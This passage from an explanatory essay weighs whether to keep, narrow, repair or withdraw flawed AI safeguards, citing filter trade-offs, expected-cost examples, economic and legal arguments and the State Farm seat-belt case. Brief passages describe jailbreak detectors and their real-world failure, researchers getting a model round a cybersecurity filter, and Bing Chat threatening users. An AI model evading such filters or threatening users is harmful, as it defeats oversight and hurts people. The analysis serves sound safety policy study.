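# Whether to withdraw an imperfect AI safeguard before a better one has been validated

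## What it means to withdraw an imperfect AI safeguard

AI safeguards are measures that companies and governments adopt to reduce the harm AI systems might do. Many have flaws that their owners know about. For example, a company's chatbot might have a filter that lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. If engineers are building a better filter but have not tested it yet, the company has to decide whether to leave the old one running, change it or switch it off in the meantime.

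Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced a similar choice in 2026. In June it released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, because its own assessments suggested that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic expected the filter to divert many people's legitimate questions to a less capable model, but preferred this to delaying Fable 5 by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August it replaced the filter with a retrained version, which diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions in the company's tests but still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

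### Safeguards and their five forms

In the broad sense, a safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a British government guide for developers, has a narrower scope: technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. But the dilemma is much the same for a warning label or a statute, so the broad sense is more useful here. It takes in five forms:

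- A filter is separate software that screens requests or answers, like the one on Fable 5.
- A trained refusal is a tendency to decline that developers build into the model itself, as when a chatbot will not explain how to make a bomb.
- A warning to users tells people something about the system or its output. An "AI-generated" label on a picture is one.
- A company rule sets out what the company's products may do. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported one that applies even when the teenager's question "appears harmless".
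- A law binds developers from outside, as California's SB 53 does by requiring transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.

The forms overlap in practice. OpenAI's firearms rule affects a conversation only when a filter or a trained refusal enforces it, so the company could drop the rule and leave the filter running, or drop the filter and keep the rule. Developers also stack safeguards on purpose. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy, known as defence in depth, in which a harmful request that gets past one layer may still meet another. Removing a layer can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the layers around it.

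Researchers know more about the flaws of technical safeguards such as filters than about the flaws of AI laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls technical safeguards "useful but imperfect" and says it is too early to assess in detail how laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act will affect actual risks. In medicine, *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions* (Norton and Chambers, 2020) distinguishes ineffective practices, which good studies have shown not to work, from untested ones, which nobody has studied. By this distinction, the recent AI laws are untested for now.

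### Four ways of being imperfect

A miss is a harmful case that the safeguard lets through. A false alarm is a harmless case that it blocks or treats as harmful. Some filters score each request and block those that score above a threshold the owner sets. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Sometimes a small increase in false alarms can prevent many misses. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. With one detector on the Llama-2 model, lowering the threshold raised detection of one family of attacks from 11 to 100 per cent, while false alarms rose from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent of harmless prompts.

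Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its cybersecurity filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that the filter should have kept it from discussing. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

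A better filter can partly avoid the trade-off. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe automated monitors at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools. Initially, only 0.6 per cent of the monitors' flags identified a real failure. The team had the monitors judge each case several times and raise a flag only when every run agreed. It also chose the judging model separately for each monitor and softened the criteria. Confirmed false flags fell by 99 per cent, the share of correct flags rose to 49 per cent, and the monitors still caught every failure in a test set. That set was synthetic and contained only severe failures, so it could not show whether the monitors had begun to miss milder ones.

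Some safeguards do harm even when their verdicts are right. In an example from outside AI, the messaging platform Discord had a vendor review photos of government IDs when users appealed decisions about their age. Discord said a breach at a service provider may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

Refusals can also hurt, though the evidence is less clear. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt, scripted refusal can isolate a person in severe distress and so increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the neutral 4, even though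 the examples came from news stories and online discussions that leaned towards bad experiences. Individual ratings varied widely, and only 13 of the users had received such a refusal themselves. The results are more consistent with refusals helping some people and hurting others than with refusals being harmful in general.

The remaining fault is false assurance, which arises when people count on a safeguard for protection it does not give. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025) showed news posts to 1,354 people, some of whom saw labels on AI-generated images. The labels helped a little with false posts that used AI images, which participants rejected 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false posts illustrated with human-made images, which carried no label.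 They may have taken the missing label as a sign that the post was true.

A safeguard can also give its owners false assurance. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined AI assistants for biology with a controller added downstream of the model provider's own blocking. Two of these systems passed a test of telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and an owner could easily have credited the controllers. When the researchers separated the contributions, the provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points and the controllers for −4.3 and 0. An owner who trusted the controllers and dropped the provider's blocking would have removed the only part that worked.

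These faults call for different remedies. Misses are a reason to repair a safeguard or add another layer behind it. They are a weak reason to switch it off, since the harmful requests it does catch would then get through too. The owner can reduce false alarms by narrowing the safeguard or making it more accurate. Greater accuracy would not have helped Discord's users, because even a flawless reviewer of ID photographs has to collect them. In such a case the owner must change how the safeguard works, or end it if the harm is inherent in the method. Better accuracy may not remove false assurance either. In the labelling experiment, people who saw only correct labels did not do measurably better on false posts with human-made images than people who saw some wrong labels. Telling users what a label does not cover looks more promising than perfecting the label, although the experiment did not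 test that.

A safeguard's mix of faults can also change over time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on the use of AI in scholarly publishing, points out that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users continue to face its false alarms. A filter that did more good than harm at launch may therefore stop doing so, even if nobody changes it.

### The options

The owner has more options than keeping or withdrawing the safeguard. Norton and Chambers distinguish four ways of cutting back a medical practice: removing, replacing, reducing and restricting it. The options for an AI safeguard are shown below, with the chatbot filter as the example.

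| Option | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| Keep | Leaves the filter running unchanged |
| Narrow | Keeps the filter but applies it to fewer cases, for instance only to questions about weapons |
| Repair | Adjusts or retrains the filter so that it makes fewer errors |
| Replace | Ends the filter at the moment another safeguard takes over its task |
| Withdraw | Ends the filter with nothing validated in its place |
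| Keep while testing a successor | Leaves the old filter in charge and runs the new one alongside it, recording its verdicts without acting on them |

Some decisions fit more than one row. Anthropic's August update was a narrowing, because the filter stopped applying to many everyday health questions, but it was also a repair, because the company made the change by retraining. A company that swaps its filter for an untested one is harder to classify. The swap looks like a replacement, because another safeguard has taken over the task, but it is also a withdrawal, because the new safeguard hasn't been validated. It exposes users to much the same uncertainty as a withdrawal with no replacement.

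It also matters what the owner is ending. *De-implementation of inequitable methadone policy and treatment* applies the medical scheme to American rules on treating opioid addiction. It finds no compelling case for removing methadone treatment and instead targets the low-value policies around it. An AI company can likewise separate a filter from, say, the practice of suspending every account that triggers it.

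Withdrawing a safeguard also involves choosing how quickly to do it. Norton and Chambers note that people can be harmed when a practice ends too quickly or not quickly enough. Public health researchers use the term "mis-implementation" for the two underlying errors, which *Taking stock* describes as ending an effective programme that should continue and continuing an ineffective one that should end.

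### What "validated" requires

A safeguard is validated once someone has shown that it meets a standard fixed in advance, under conditions close to those of real use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, takes a similar definition from an international standard, describing validation as objective evidence that something fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, and adds that test sets should represent the conditions of expected use. In the AI Security Institute's process, developers first state what the safeguards must achieve and describe the ones they plan to use. Then they gather evidence, which outside parties either collect or check, and plan regular retests because new jailbreaks keep appearing. They decide whether the evidence is enough only after completing these steps.

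Fixing the standard before seeing the results keeps an owner from picking whichever measure came out well. In the biology study, the systems distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones on new tasks. But the researchers also applied a 20 per cent limit to the blocking of harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones, and the systems failed it, with upper confidence bounds of 51.8 and 40.9 per cent. An owner who chose the standard afterwards could have reported only the first result.

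Safeguards with good laboratory results most often fall short on the requirement of realistic conditions. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that about 5 per cent of harmless prompts from a curated collection would trigger it, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had typed. The detector they studied most closely had a false alarm rate of between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the model. When the researchers reset the threshold using real prompts, false alarms on Llama-2 fell to 5.4 per cent, but average detection across twelve families of attack also fell, from 96.5 to 57 per cent. On real traffic, the detector could not combine high detection with few false alarms, as it had in the curated test. The four models in the study were small and, by late 2026, old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. The simulated attackers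 also only submitted published jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detector, so the results overstate how well it would work against attackers who did.

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns that results on a deliberately adversarial test set show how a filter fails, not its error rates on ordinary traffic. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gaps in evidence partly to how quickly developers build and release models, which makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions. By the time a careful test ends, the safeguard may be protecting a different model.

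The old safeguard may never have met this standard either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the varied real uses of AI. An old filter does have a record, but it is lopsided because users complain about false alarms, while a miss tends to go unnoticed unless someone looks for it or harm follows. An owner who judges the filter by complaints will therefore tend to notice its false alarms more than its misses.

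### The main positions

People disagree about what the owner should do by default when no better safeguard has been validated. Some think the existing one should stay until someone has proved that something better works, so the person who wants to withdraw it must produce the evidence.

Others think that whoever wants to keep a safeguard must show that it has a benefit. On this view, if a filter's owner or a law's defenders cannot do so, the safeguard should be withdrawn even if no replacement is ready.

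A third group would have the owner decide case by case rather than follow a fixed default of keeping or withdrawing the safeguard. The owner would estimate the expected harm of each option and choose the one with the least. This requires figures for how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does.

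## Arguments from expected cost, irreversibility and burden of proof

An owner who decides case by case has to weigh the harm a safeguard prevents against the harm it does. The simplest version of this sum compares the safeguard with having nothing in its place. It is worth keeping if

harms prevented × cost of one harm > false alarms × cost of one false alarm + running costs.

Running costs include computing power, staff time and the delay that a check adds to each answer. The formula's result can change a lot depending on figures that few owners know, as an invented example shows.

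### A worked example

A hypothetical chatbot service has 10 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Each day it blocks 600 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If running costs are negligible, the filter breaks even when preventing one harm is worth about 167 wrongful blocks (100,000 divided by 600). An owner who values a prevented harm at less than that should prefer no filter.

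Suppose the owner decides that one harm is as bad as 200 wrongful blocks. Preventing 600 harms a day is then worth as much as avoiding 120,000 wrongful blocks. The filter causes 100,000 wrongful blocks a day, so the net benefit of keeping it is equivalent to avoiding about 20,000 a day.

The company's engineers have also built a successor. They know it wrongly blocks only 0.5 per cent of harmless conversations, but they think it equally likely to catch 90 per cent or only 20 per cent of the harmful ones. At 90 per cent, the successor would be worth about 130,000 blocks a day. At 20 per cent, it would be worth about minus 10,000, which is worse than no filter. A 30-day test would show which catch rate is correct.

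The table gives the expected value of four courses of action, in millions of blocks. The columns show how long the successor would be used before becoming obsolete if it started today. In the two rows with a test, the owner adopts the successor if it passes and otherwise goes back to the old filter.

| Course | 60 days | 110 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the old filter and test for 30 days | 2.25 | 6.00 | 25.13 |
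| Test for 30 days with the old filter on | 2.85 | 6.60 | 25.73 |
| Swap at once; a bad successor goes unnoticed | 3.60 | 6.60 | 21.90 |
| Swap at once; the owner reverses a bad swap after 7 days | 4.40 | 8.15 | 27.27 |

Withdrawing the old filter during the test results in 600,000 fewer blocks than leaving it on. This has no benefit, because the engineers can test the new filter just as well by running it alongside the old one, a method called shadow running.

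The choice between testing and swapping at once is closer. An untested successor is worth 60,000 blocks a day on average, 40,000 more than the old filter, so the owner loses 1.2 million blocks by keeping the old filter for a 30-day test. After the test, the owner is 15,000 blocks a day better off than with an untested swap, because a bad successor never goes live. Making up the 1.2 million takes 80 days from the end of the test. If a bad swap would go unnoticed, testing first is therefore better when the successor would still be in use more than about 110 days after the test begins.

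The answer changes if the owner would quickly notice a bad swap and restore the old filter. A bad successor that runs for a week does 210,000 blocks' worth of damage compared with the old filter, while testing a good one first delays it by a month and loses the equivalent of 3.3 million blocks. Good and bad successors are equally likely, so swapping at once has the lower expected loss as long as the owner would discover the fault within about 110 days.

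But an owner who judged the swap by complaints would think it a success, because the bad successor halves the number of wrongful blocks and complaints would fall. Meanwhile, the number of harmful conversations that get through would double, from 400 to 800 a day among 10 million. The owner could realistically reverse the swap quickly only if somebody sampled conversations for missed harm, and harm this rare takes a large sample to measure.

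The results also depend heavily on the value of 200. At 100, the old filter does more harm than good, and the owner should switch it off before the test ends. Above 1,000, the old filter is worth more than the average untested successor, so swapping immediately is worse from the first day.

Not every catch prevents a harm, either. If half the people whom the filter stops simply reword the request or use another chatbot, the filter prevents 300 harms a day and the break-even value doubles to about 333. If preventing one harm is worth 200 wrongful blocks, the filter would then do more harm than good. The owner might still do better to narrow the filter than to drop it. Suppose that questions about weapons and poisons make up 5 per cent of conversations but include 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A filter covering only those questions would break even at about nine wrongful blocks per harm. Harmless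 questions about poisons look more like harmful ones, so its false alarm rate would probably be higher than 1 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, it would break even at about 92.

### The value of waiting

In the example, the case for testing depends on how long a mistake would last. Economists have a separate argument about permanent mistakes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth.

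Suppose that developing a valley would bring benefits of 10 million dollars, while preserving it will prove to be worth either nothing or 18 million, at even odds, for an average of 9 million. A planner who compares only the averages will build now. But if a year's delay would reveal the value of preservation and reduce the benefits of development by 1 million, waiting is better. The planner could then preserve the valley if it is worth 18 million and otherwise build for 9 million, for an average of 13.5 million. Without the prospect of learning the value of preservation, waiting a year would be worth only 9 million, so that prospect is worth 4.5 million.

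Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

The argument favours keeping an AI safeguard when withdrawing it would be harder to undo than keeping it. Engineers can switch a filter back on in minutes, but they cannot recover instructions for making a pathogen that someone copied while it was off. A legislature that repeals a law may need years to find a majority for it again. Keeping a safeguard can also do permanent damage. A platform that checks ages by collecting identity documents, as Discord's vendor did in some appeals, puts more people at risk of a leak every day, and nobody can take back a leaked passport photo. In that case, the value of waiting favours suspending the check until the platform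 knows how secure it is.

Waiting for more evidence helps only if someone is testing the successor or measuring what the old filter misses. An owner who keeps a safeguard because the evidence is uncertain should be able to name the study that will reduce the uncertainty and say when it will finish.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption holds for the catch rate of a new filter, which engineers can learn by shadow running, but not for the effect of a warning that every user sees, because the company never observes how people behave without it. The company can learn more by removing the warning for a small random group of users, so in this case the value of information supports a partial withdrawal.

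### Chesterton's fence and status quo bias

Another argument for caution applies when a reformer does not know what a safeguard is for. The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and may let him destroy the fence once he can explain its use. Stafforini's *Chesterton's fence* traces the passage to Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*.

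Chesterton's rule permits removing a safeguard once someone can explain why it was introduced, a much weaker requirement than proof that removal is safe. This is a sensible precaution for AI systems with several layers of protection, because it is often unclear which layer is providing the protection, as in the biology study described earlier.

The rule is less helpful once the purpose is known. Everyone may agree that a warning is meant to stop people from relying on bad medical advice, but still not know whether it works. The rule can also protect a safeguard indefinitely if the engineer who designed it has left the company and there are no notes. A reasonable owner would limit the search for the safeguard's purpose. If people who know the system have looked properly and found none, that is some evidence that none exists.

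People may also be too quick to find reasons for keeping a safeguard. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students questionnaires about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some versions presented the options neutrally, while others described one of them as the existing arrangement. Most options were more popular when described that way. They estimated that an option half of people would choose under neutral wording would attract about 59 per cent as the status quo. With four equally popular options, making one the status quo would raise its share from 25 to 38.5 per cent.

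One of their questions closely resembles choosing a filter threshold. The students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, with data on what each needed. The versions differed only in how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. The students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000.

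The choices were hypothetical and nobody paid the students for choosing well, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. The water result also need not reflect bias, since a new commissioner might reasonably treat a predecessor's decision as evidence of what works. An inherited filter threshold is similar evidence if engineers chose it after testing several on real traffic, but it is very weak evidence if it is only the software's default setting.

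Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias, originally for debates about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. A person who answers yes has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Few levels can have that property, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect the bias.

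Suppose a safety team opposes any loosening of the filter in the worked example because more harmful requests would get through. If it also opposes tightening the filter to catch more of them, which would wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless conversations, it should explain to the company why 1 per cent is right. It may have a good reason, such as a test in which 1 per cent gave the best balance. Bostrom and Ord also accept that keeping the status quo can be justified when the costs of changing it outweigh the gain, or when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.

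They add a second version that accounts for such costs. Suppose a model update makes the filter oversensitive, raising false alarms from 1 to 2 per cent, and the company loosens the filter to bring them back to 1 per cent. Later, another update fixes the oversensitivity. With the looser setting still in place, false alarms drop to 0.5 per cent, but more harmful requests get through than before the first update. If the company would not now tighten the filter to restore the old balance, it seems to prefer the looser setting, and it probably had good reason to loosen the filter even before the first update.

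Both versions work best for small changes to something that varies by degrees. Bostrom and Ord concede that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, and complete withdrawal is about as large as a change to a filter can be. For that decision, it may be more useful to ask whether the company would install the filter today, on the present evidence, if the service had never had it. The question is just as useful after a withdrawal, because once a filter has been off for six months, having no filter is the status quo and the bias favors leaving it off.

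### Letting the stakes set the burden of proof

Chesterton puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to remove something, while Bostrom and Ord put it on the person who thinks the present level is best. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake, but the expected-cost comparison can.

Suppose the owner of the old filter does not know whether preventing a harm is worth 100 wrongful blocks or 2,000. If the true figure is 100, keeping the filter is worse than withdrawing it by the equivalent of 40,000 wrongful blocks a day. If it is 2,000, withdrawing the filter is worse by the equivalent of 1.1 million a day. The owner should then keep the filter unless the lower figure is more than about 96 per cent likely, which puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to withdraw it.

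If the two possible figures are instead 20 and 200, keeping the filter by mistake does harm equivalent to 88,000 blocks a day, while withdrawing it by mistake does harm equivalent to only 20,000. The filter should therefore be withdrawn unless the higher figure is more than about 81 per cent likely, which puts the burden of proof on its defenders.

This is an argument against both fixed defaults. A filter that blocks instructions for a biological weapon should usually stay until there is strong evidence against it, but a filter that blocks mild swearing should not get the same protection. Fixed defaults have a practical advantage, because without one a company with a commercial interest in the outcome can choose figures that give the answer it wants. Courts also allocate the burden of proof by legal rules, not by calculating expected cost. But a default that ignores the stakes will be badly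 wrong for some safeguards, and a safeguard's owner can make manipulation harder by publishing the figures before deciding.

The burden of proof determines which side should win when evidence is missing, but it doesn't have to determine who collects the evidence. The owner has the logs and can run the tests, so it makes sense for the owner to collect it either way.

### Whether a flawed safeguard can be worse than none

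The comparison so far assumes that the safeguard does not change the number of harmful cases. That may be false, because people who feel protected may take more risks. A user might stop checking a chatbot's medical answers because the company advertises a safety filter, or a manager might cancel a human review because the filter seems to make it unnecessary.

A filter that catches 60 per cent of 1,000 harmful cases lets 400 through. It would be worse than no filter only if the false sense of security raised the number of harmful cases, before filtering, above 2,500. The threshold would be 1,250 for a filter that catches 20 per cent, and about 1,031 for a warning that prevents 3 per cent. If a safeguard prevents a share *c* of harmful cases, it becomes worse than nothing when people's reaction to it multiplies those cases by more than 1/(1 − *c*).

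The objection is therefore strongest against weak safeguards that people trust. Labels on AI-generated images may be an example. In the experiment described earlier, they had a small benefit, but participants were also more likely to believe false posts that carried no label. Strong filters would be harmful on balance only if people's behaviour changed dramatically.

A good record can make people complacent, just as a safeguard can. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before it exploded on its tenth. A filter with no known failures may reassure its owner in the same way, particularly if nobody is looking for misses.

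Withdrawing a safeguard corrects false assurance only if people learn that it is gone. If a company switches off a filter without telling its users, they will be just as confident but less protected. Telling them what the filter misses is usually a better first step than removing it.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, that safety measures can postpone a failure until it is much larger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall but will take her higher first, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same structure and four premises:

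- A safety failure will occur. They take a failure to be an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will be.
- Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a hard-to-believe conclusion, and they ask readers which premise is wrong.

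Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the one before, while causing damage takes no precision. They add that even if safety and danger stayed level on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't make failure certain. A constant 1 per cent chance of failure each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty in the long run, but a chance that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year never adds up to more than 2 per cent. Failure is therefore certain only if safety improves too slowly, which is the point in dispute.

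The premise that later failures are worse is plausible for systems whose abilities keep growing. But some safeguards limit the damage as well as delaying the failure. Cappelen and colleagues grant that fixed handholds might be a good idea for their climber, since she could grab them as she fell and land more softly, even from a greater height. An AI monitor that can stop an agent halfway through a harmful task is more like these handholds than like the climber's chalk, because it can limit the damage.

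Safety measures may well make AI more powerful by the time it first fails, but this matters less than it seems to. A climber who falls stops climbing, but the failure of one AI system may not stop anyone from building the next. In that case, withholding safety measures leads to an early disaster as well as the later one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, where only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack then hits the larger town. They accept this, but reply that the later AI disaster is not certain, and that an early one might prompt precautions that prevent it.

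If the early disaster killed 10,000 people and the later one would kill a million, the early one would need to cut the chance of the later one by only slightly more than one percentage point to save lives on balance. However, deliberate tests and near misses can also prompt precautions, without killing anyone. Cappelen and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat naive" to think that a more serious first failure would end AI development for good, and it is hard to see why a smaller one would achieve much more.

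The argument also covers fewer safeguards than its conclusion suggests. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising does not help the instruments become more dangerous. A label on AI-generated images or a rule about teenagers and firearms would be exempt for the same reason. The argument fits Anthropic's biology filter better, since the filter allowed the company to release Fable 5 sooner. But switching that filter off now would leave the model in use with less protection. If the argument works for such a filter, it supports not releasing the model, or withdrawing the model and the filter together.

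### Demands for evidence

The dispute over the burden of proof closely resembles one in AI policy about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are real but hard to document.

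One reason Casper and colleagues give is that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Effects on society are also harder to study in a laboratory than a model's abilities, so policy based on existing evidence will tend to leave them out. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

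The proposal by Casper and colleagues depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (such as a ban on certain uses of a model), and process regulation, which governs how they do it (such as a duty to report serious incidents). They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge.

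Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues criticise, wanted the risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policies. They also called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these. Supporters of evidence-based policy are now fairly close to Casper and colleagues on producing evidence. They argue more explicitly than before that policy should generate evidence as well as use it, for instance by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers who test their models.

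This debate has mostly been about adding safeguards. A demand for strong evidence makes a new rule harder to adopt, but it protects a rule that already exists, because doing nothing means keeping it. Someone who opposed an AI law for lack of evidence cannot consistently repeal it on weak evidence. They might reply that the law never met the standard and should not benefit from having been adopted anyway. That is a fair point if the law was adopted carelessly, but it does not show that repeal is harmless, particularly if companies and users have come to rely on the law.

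The tobacco industry's tactics are a reason to be suspicious of whoever gains from delay, and those who gain may be the defenders of an existing safeguard. A company that sells filters, or one whose reputation depends on appearing cautious, has an interest in asking for one more study before anyone withdraws a filter.

The distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. A government that withdraws a duty to report incidents also loses the reports that might have shown the withdrawal was a mistake. Casper and colleagues noted in February 2025 that President Trump's cancellation of an executive order on AI might permanently stall a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power. By their reasoning, rules that produce evidence should be among the last to be withdrawn. This is convincing for rules that are easy to comply with and whose reports somebody reads, but less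 so for paperwork that nobody uses. Casper and colleagues also argue that the burdens of process rules are light without measuring them. A reporting duty that has produced nothing useful in several years can be withdrawn.

The view that policy should generate evidence also suggests how to withdraw a safeguard. The owner can write down beforehand which results would justify ending it and which would justify restoring it, then remove it in stages that allow a comparison. People who expect different results can still agree on such a plan.

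A company that thinks its filter blocks too many harmless requests can go further and turn off the blocking, but keep recording what the filter would have blocked. Harmless requests then get through at once. The record will show how many requests the filter would have blocked each day, and reviewers can check a sample to see how many were harmful. If harmful requests are more common than expected, the company can turn the blocking back on. The record will not show the harmful requests that the filter always missed, or whether anyone came to harm.

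## What the law requires before a flawed safety rule is withdrawn

When an American government agency cancels a safety rule, people who lose the rule's protection can sue, so courts have had to decide who must prove what. Their answer, set out in the leading case, which was about seat belts, lies between the two fixed defaults. The agency must show that it examined the evidence and explain why it rejected less drastic options that were already part of the rule, but it does not have to prove that the public will be just as safe without the rule.

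### The State Farm case

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without requiring them to do anything. The order covered large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars from 1984. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the occupant. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

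NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 it knew that they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and that owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. A detached belt protects nobody until someone reconnects it, and the department had turned to passive restraints because drivers failed to buckle up. The agency said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, while the passive-restraint requirement would cost about $1 billion. It also feared that an expensive rule with little effect would turn the public against later safety measures. It formally cancelled the requirement before any carmaker had to comply.

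Insurers led by State Farm sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. The carmakers argued that cancelling a rule should be as easy to defend as never having made one. Justice White (1983), writing for the majority in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, rejected this because the statute on car safety treated orders establishing and revoking a standard alike. The court therefore applied the same test to both, whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave an explanation that connects it to its choice, even if they would have chosen differently.

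All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed the test on airbags. The agency objected to detachable belts, but it still thought that airbags, one of the two devices the rule already allowed, were effective. Its reasoning therefore supported, at most, removing detachable belts from the list. Yet NHTSA had not discussed an airbags-only rule. In court, the carmakers' lawyers argued against one, citing problems such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices refused to consider reasons that the agency had not given when it acted.

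NHTSA had withdrawn the rule without first considering an available fix. White did not require an agency to discuss every policy anyone can think of, only an option as readily available as airbags were. A regulator would be in NHTSA's position if it let AI companies choose between two kinds of filter, found that one did not work, and cancelled the whole requirement.

The justices split five to four on whether the agency had also been too quick to dismiss automatic belts. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with such belts, and surveys found that 84 per cent of people in these cars wore them, compared with 34 per cent in Rabbits with manual belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the buyers were not typical and the cars would not start unless the belt was connected. The majority accepted that the agency could discount the surveys, but faulted it for not considering that automatic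 belts might turn many occasional users into regular ones. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, and a driver who forgets to fasten a manual belt would still be wearing an automatic one unless somebody had detached it.

The surveys were also stronger evidence than NHTSA acknowledged. General Motors sold 13,000 Chevettes in 1980 with automatic belts but no interlock, and belt use in them was still 70 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for manual belts. This answers the objection about interlocks but not the one about unusual buyers.

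The majority's remarks on uncertainty apply to any safeguard that may not work. An agency may revoke a standard because it seriously doubts that the standard will do any good, even without direct evidence of failure. But it has to explain what the existing evidence shows and, in general, why it is cancelling the rule before looking for more; merely citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. White added in a footnote that NHTSA could have suspended the requirement while it studied an airbags-only rule.

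Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three others, thought NHTSA's explanation about detachable belts was adequate. The agency had admitted that belt use would probably rise a little and had judged the increase not worth the cost. Rehnquist also noted that a new president had taken office in 1981, and wrote that when voters change the government, its agencies have a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing the costs and benefits of their rules.

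### The government's objection

The appeals court had been harder on NHTSA than the Supreme Court was. It held that, without better evidence, only "a well justified refusal to seek more evidence" could save the rescission. Solicitor General Rex Lee argued the government's case at the Supreme Court hearing in April 1983. According to the transcript of *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), he complained that the lower court had presumed in favour of the old rule instead of the agency's present judgement. When nobody can know how many drivers will wear a belt, Lee said, "the location of the burden will usually be determinative".

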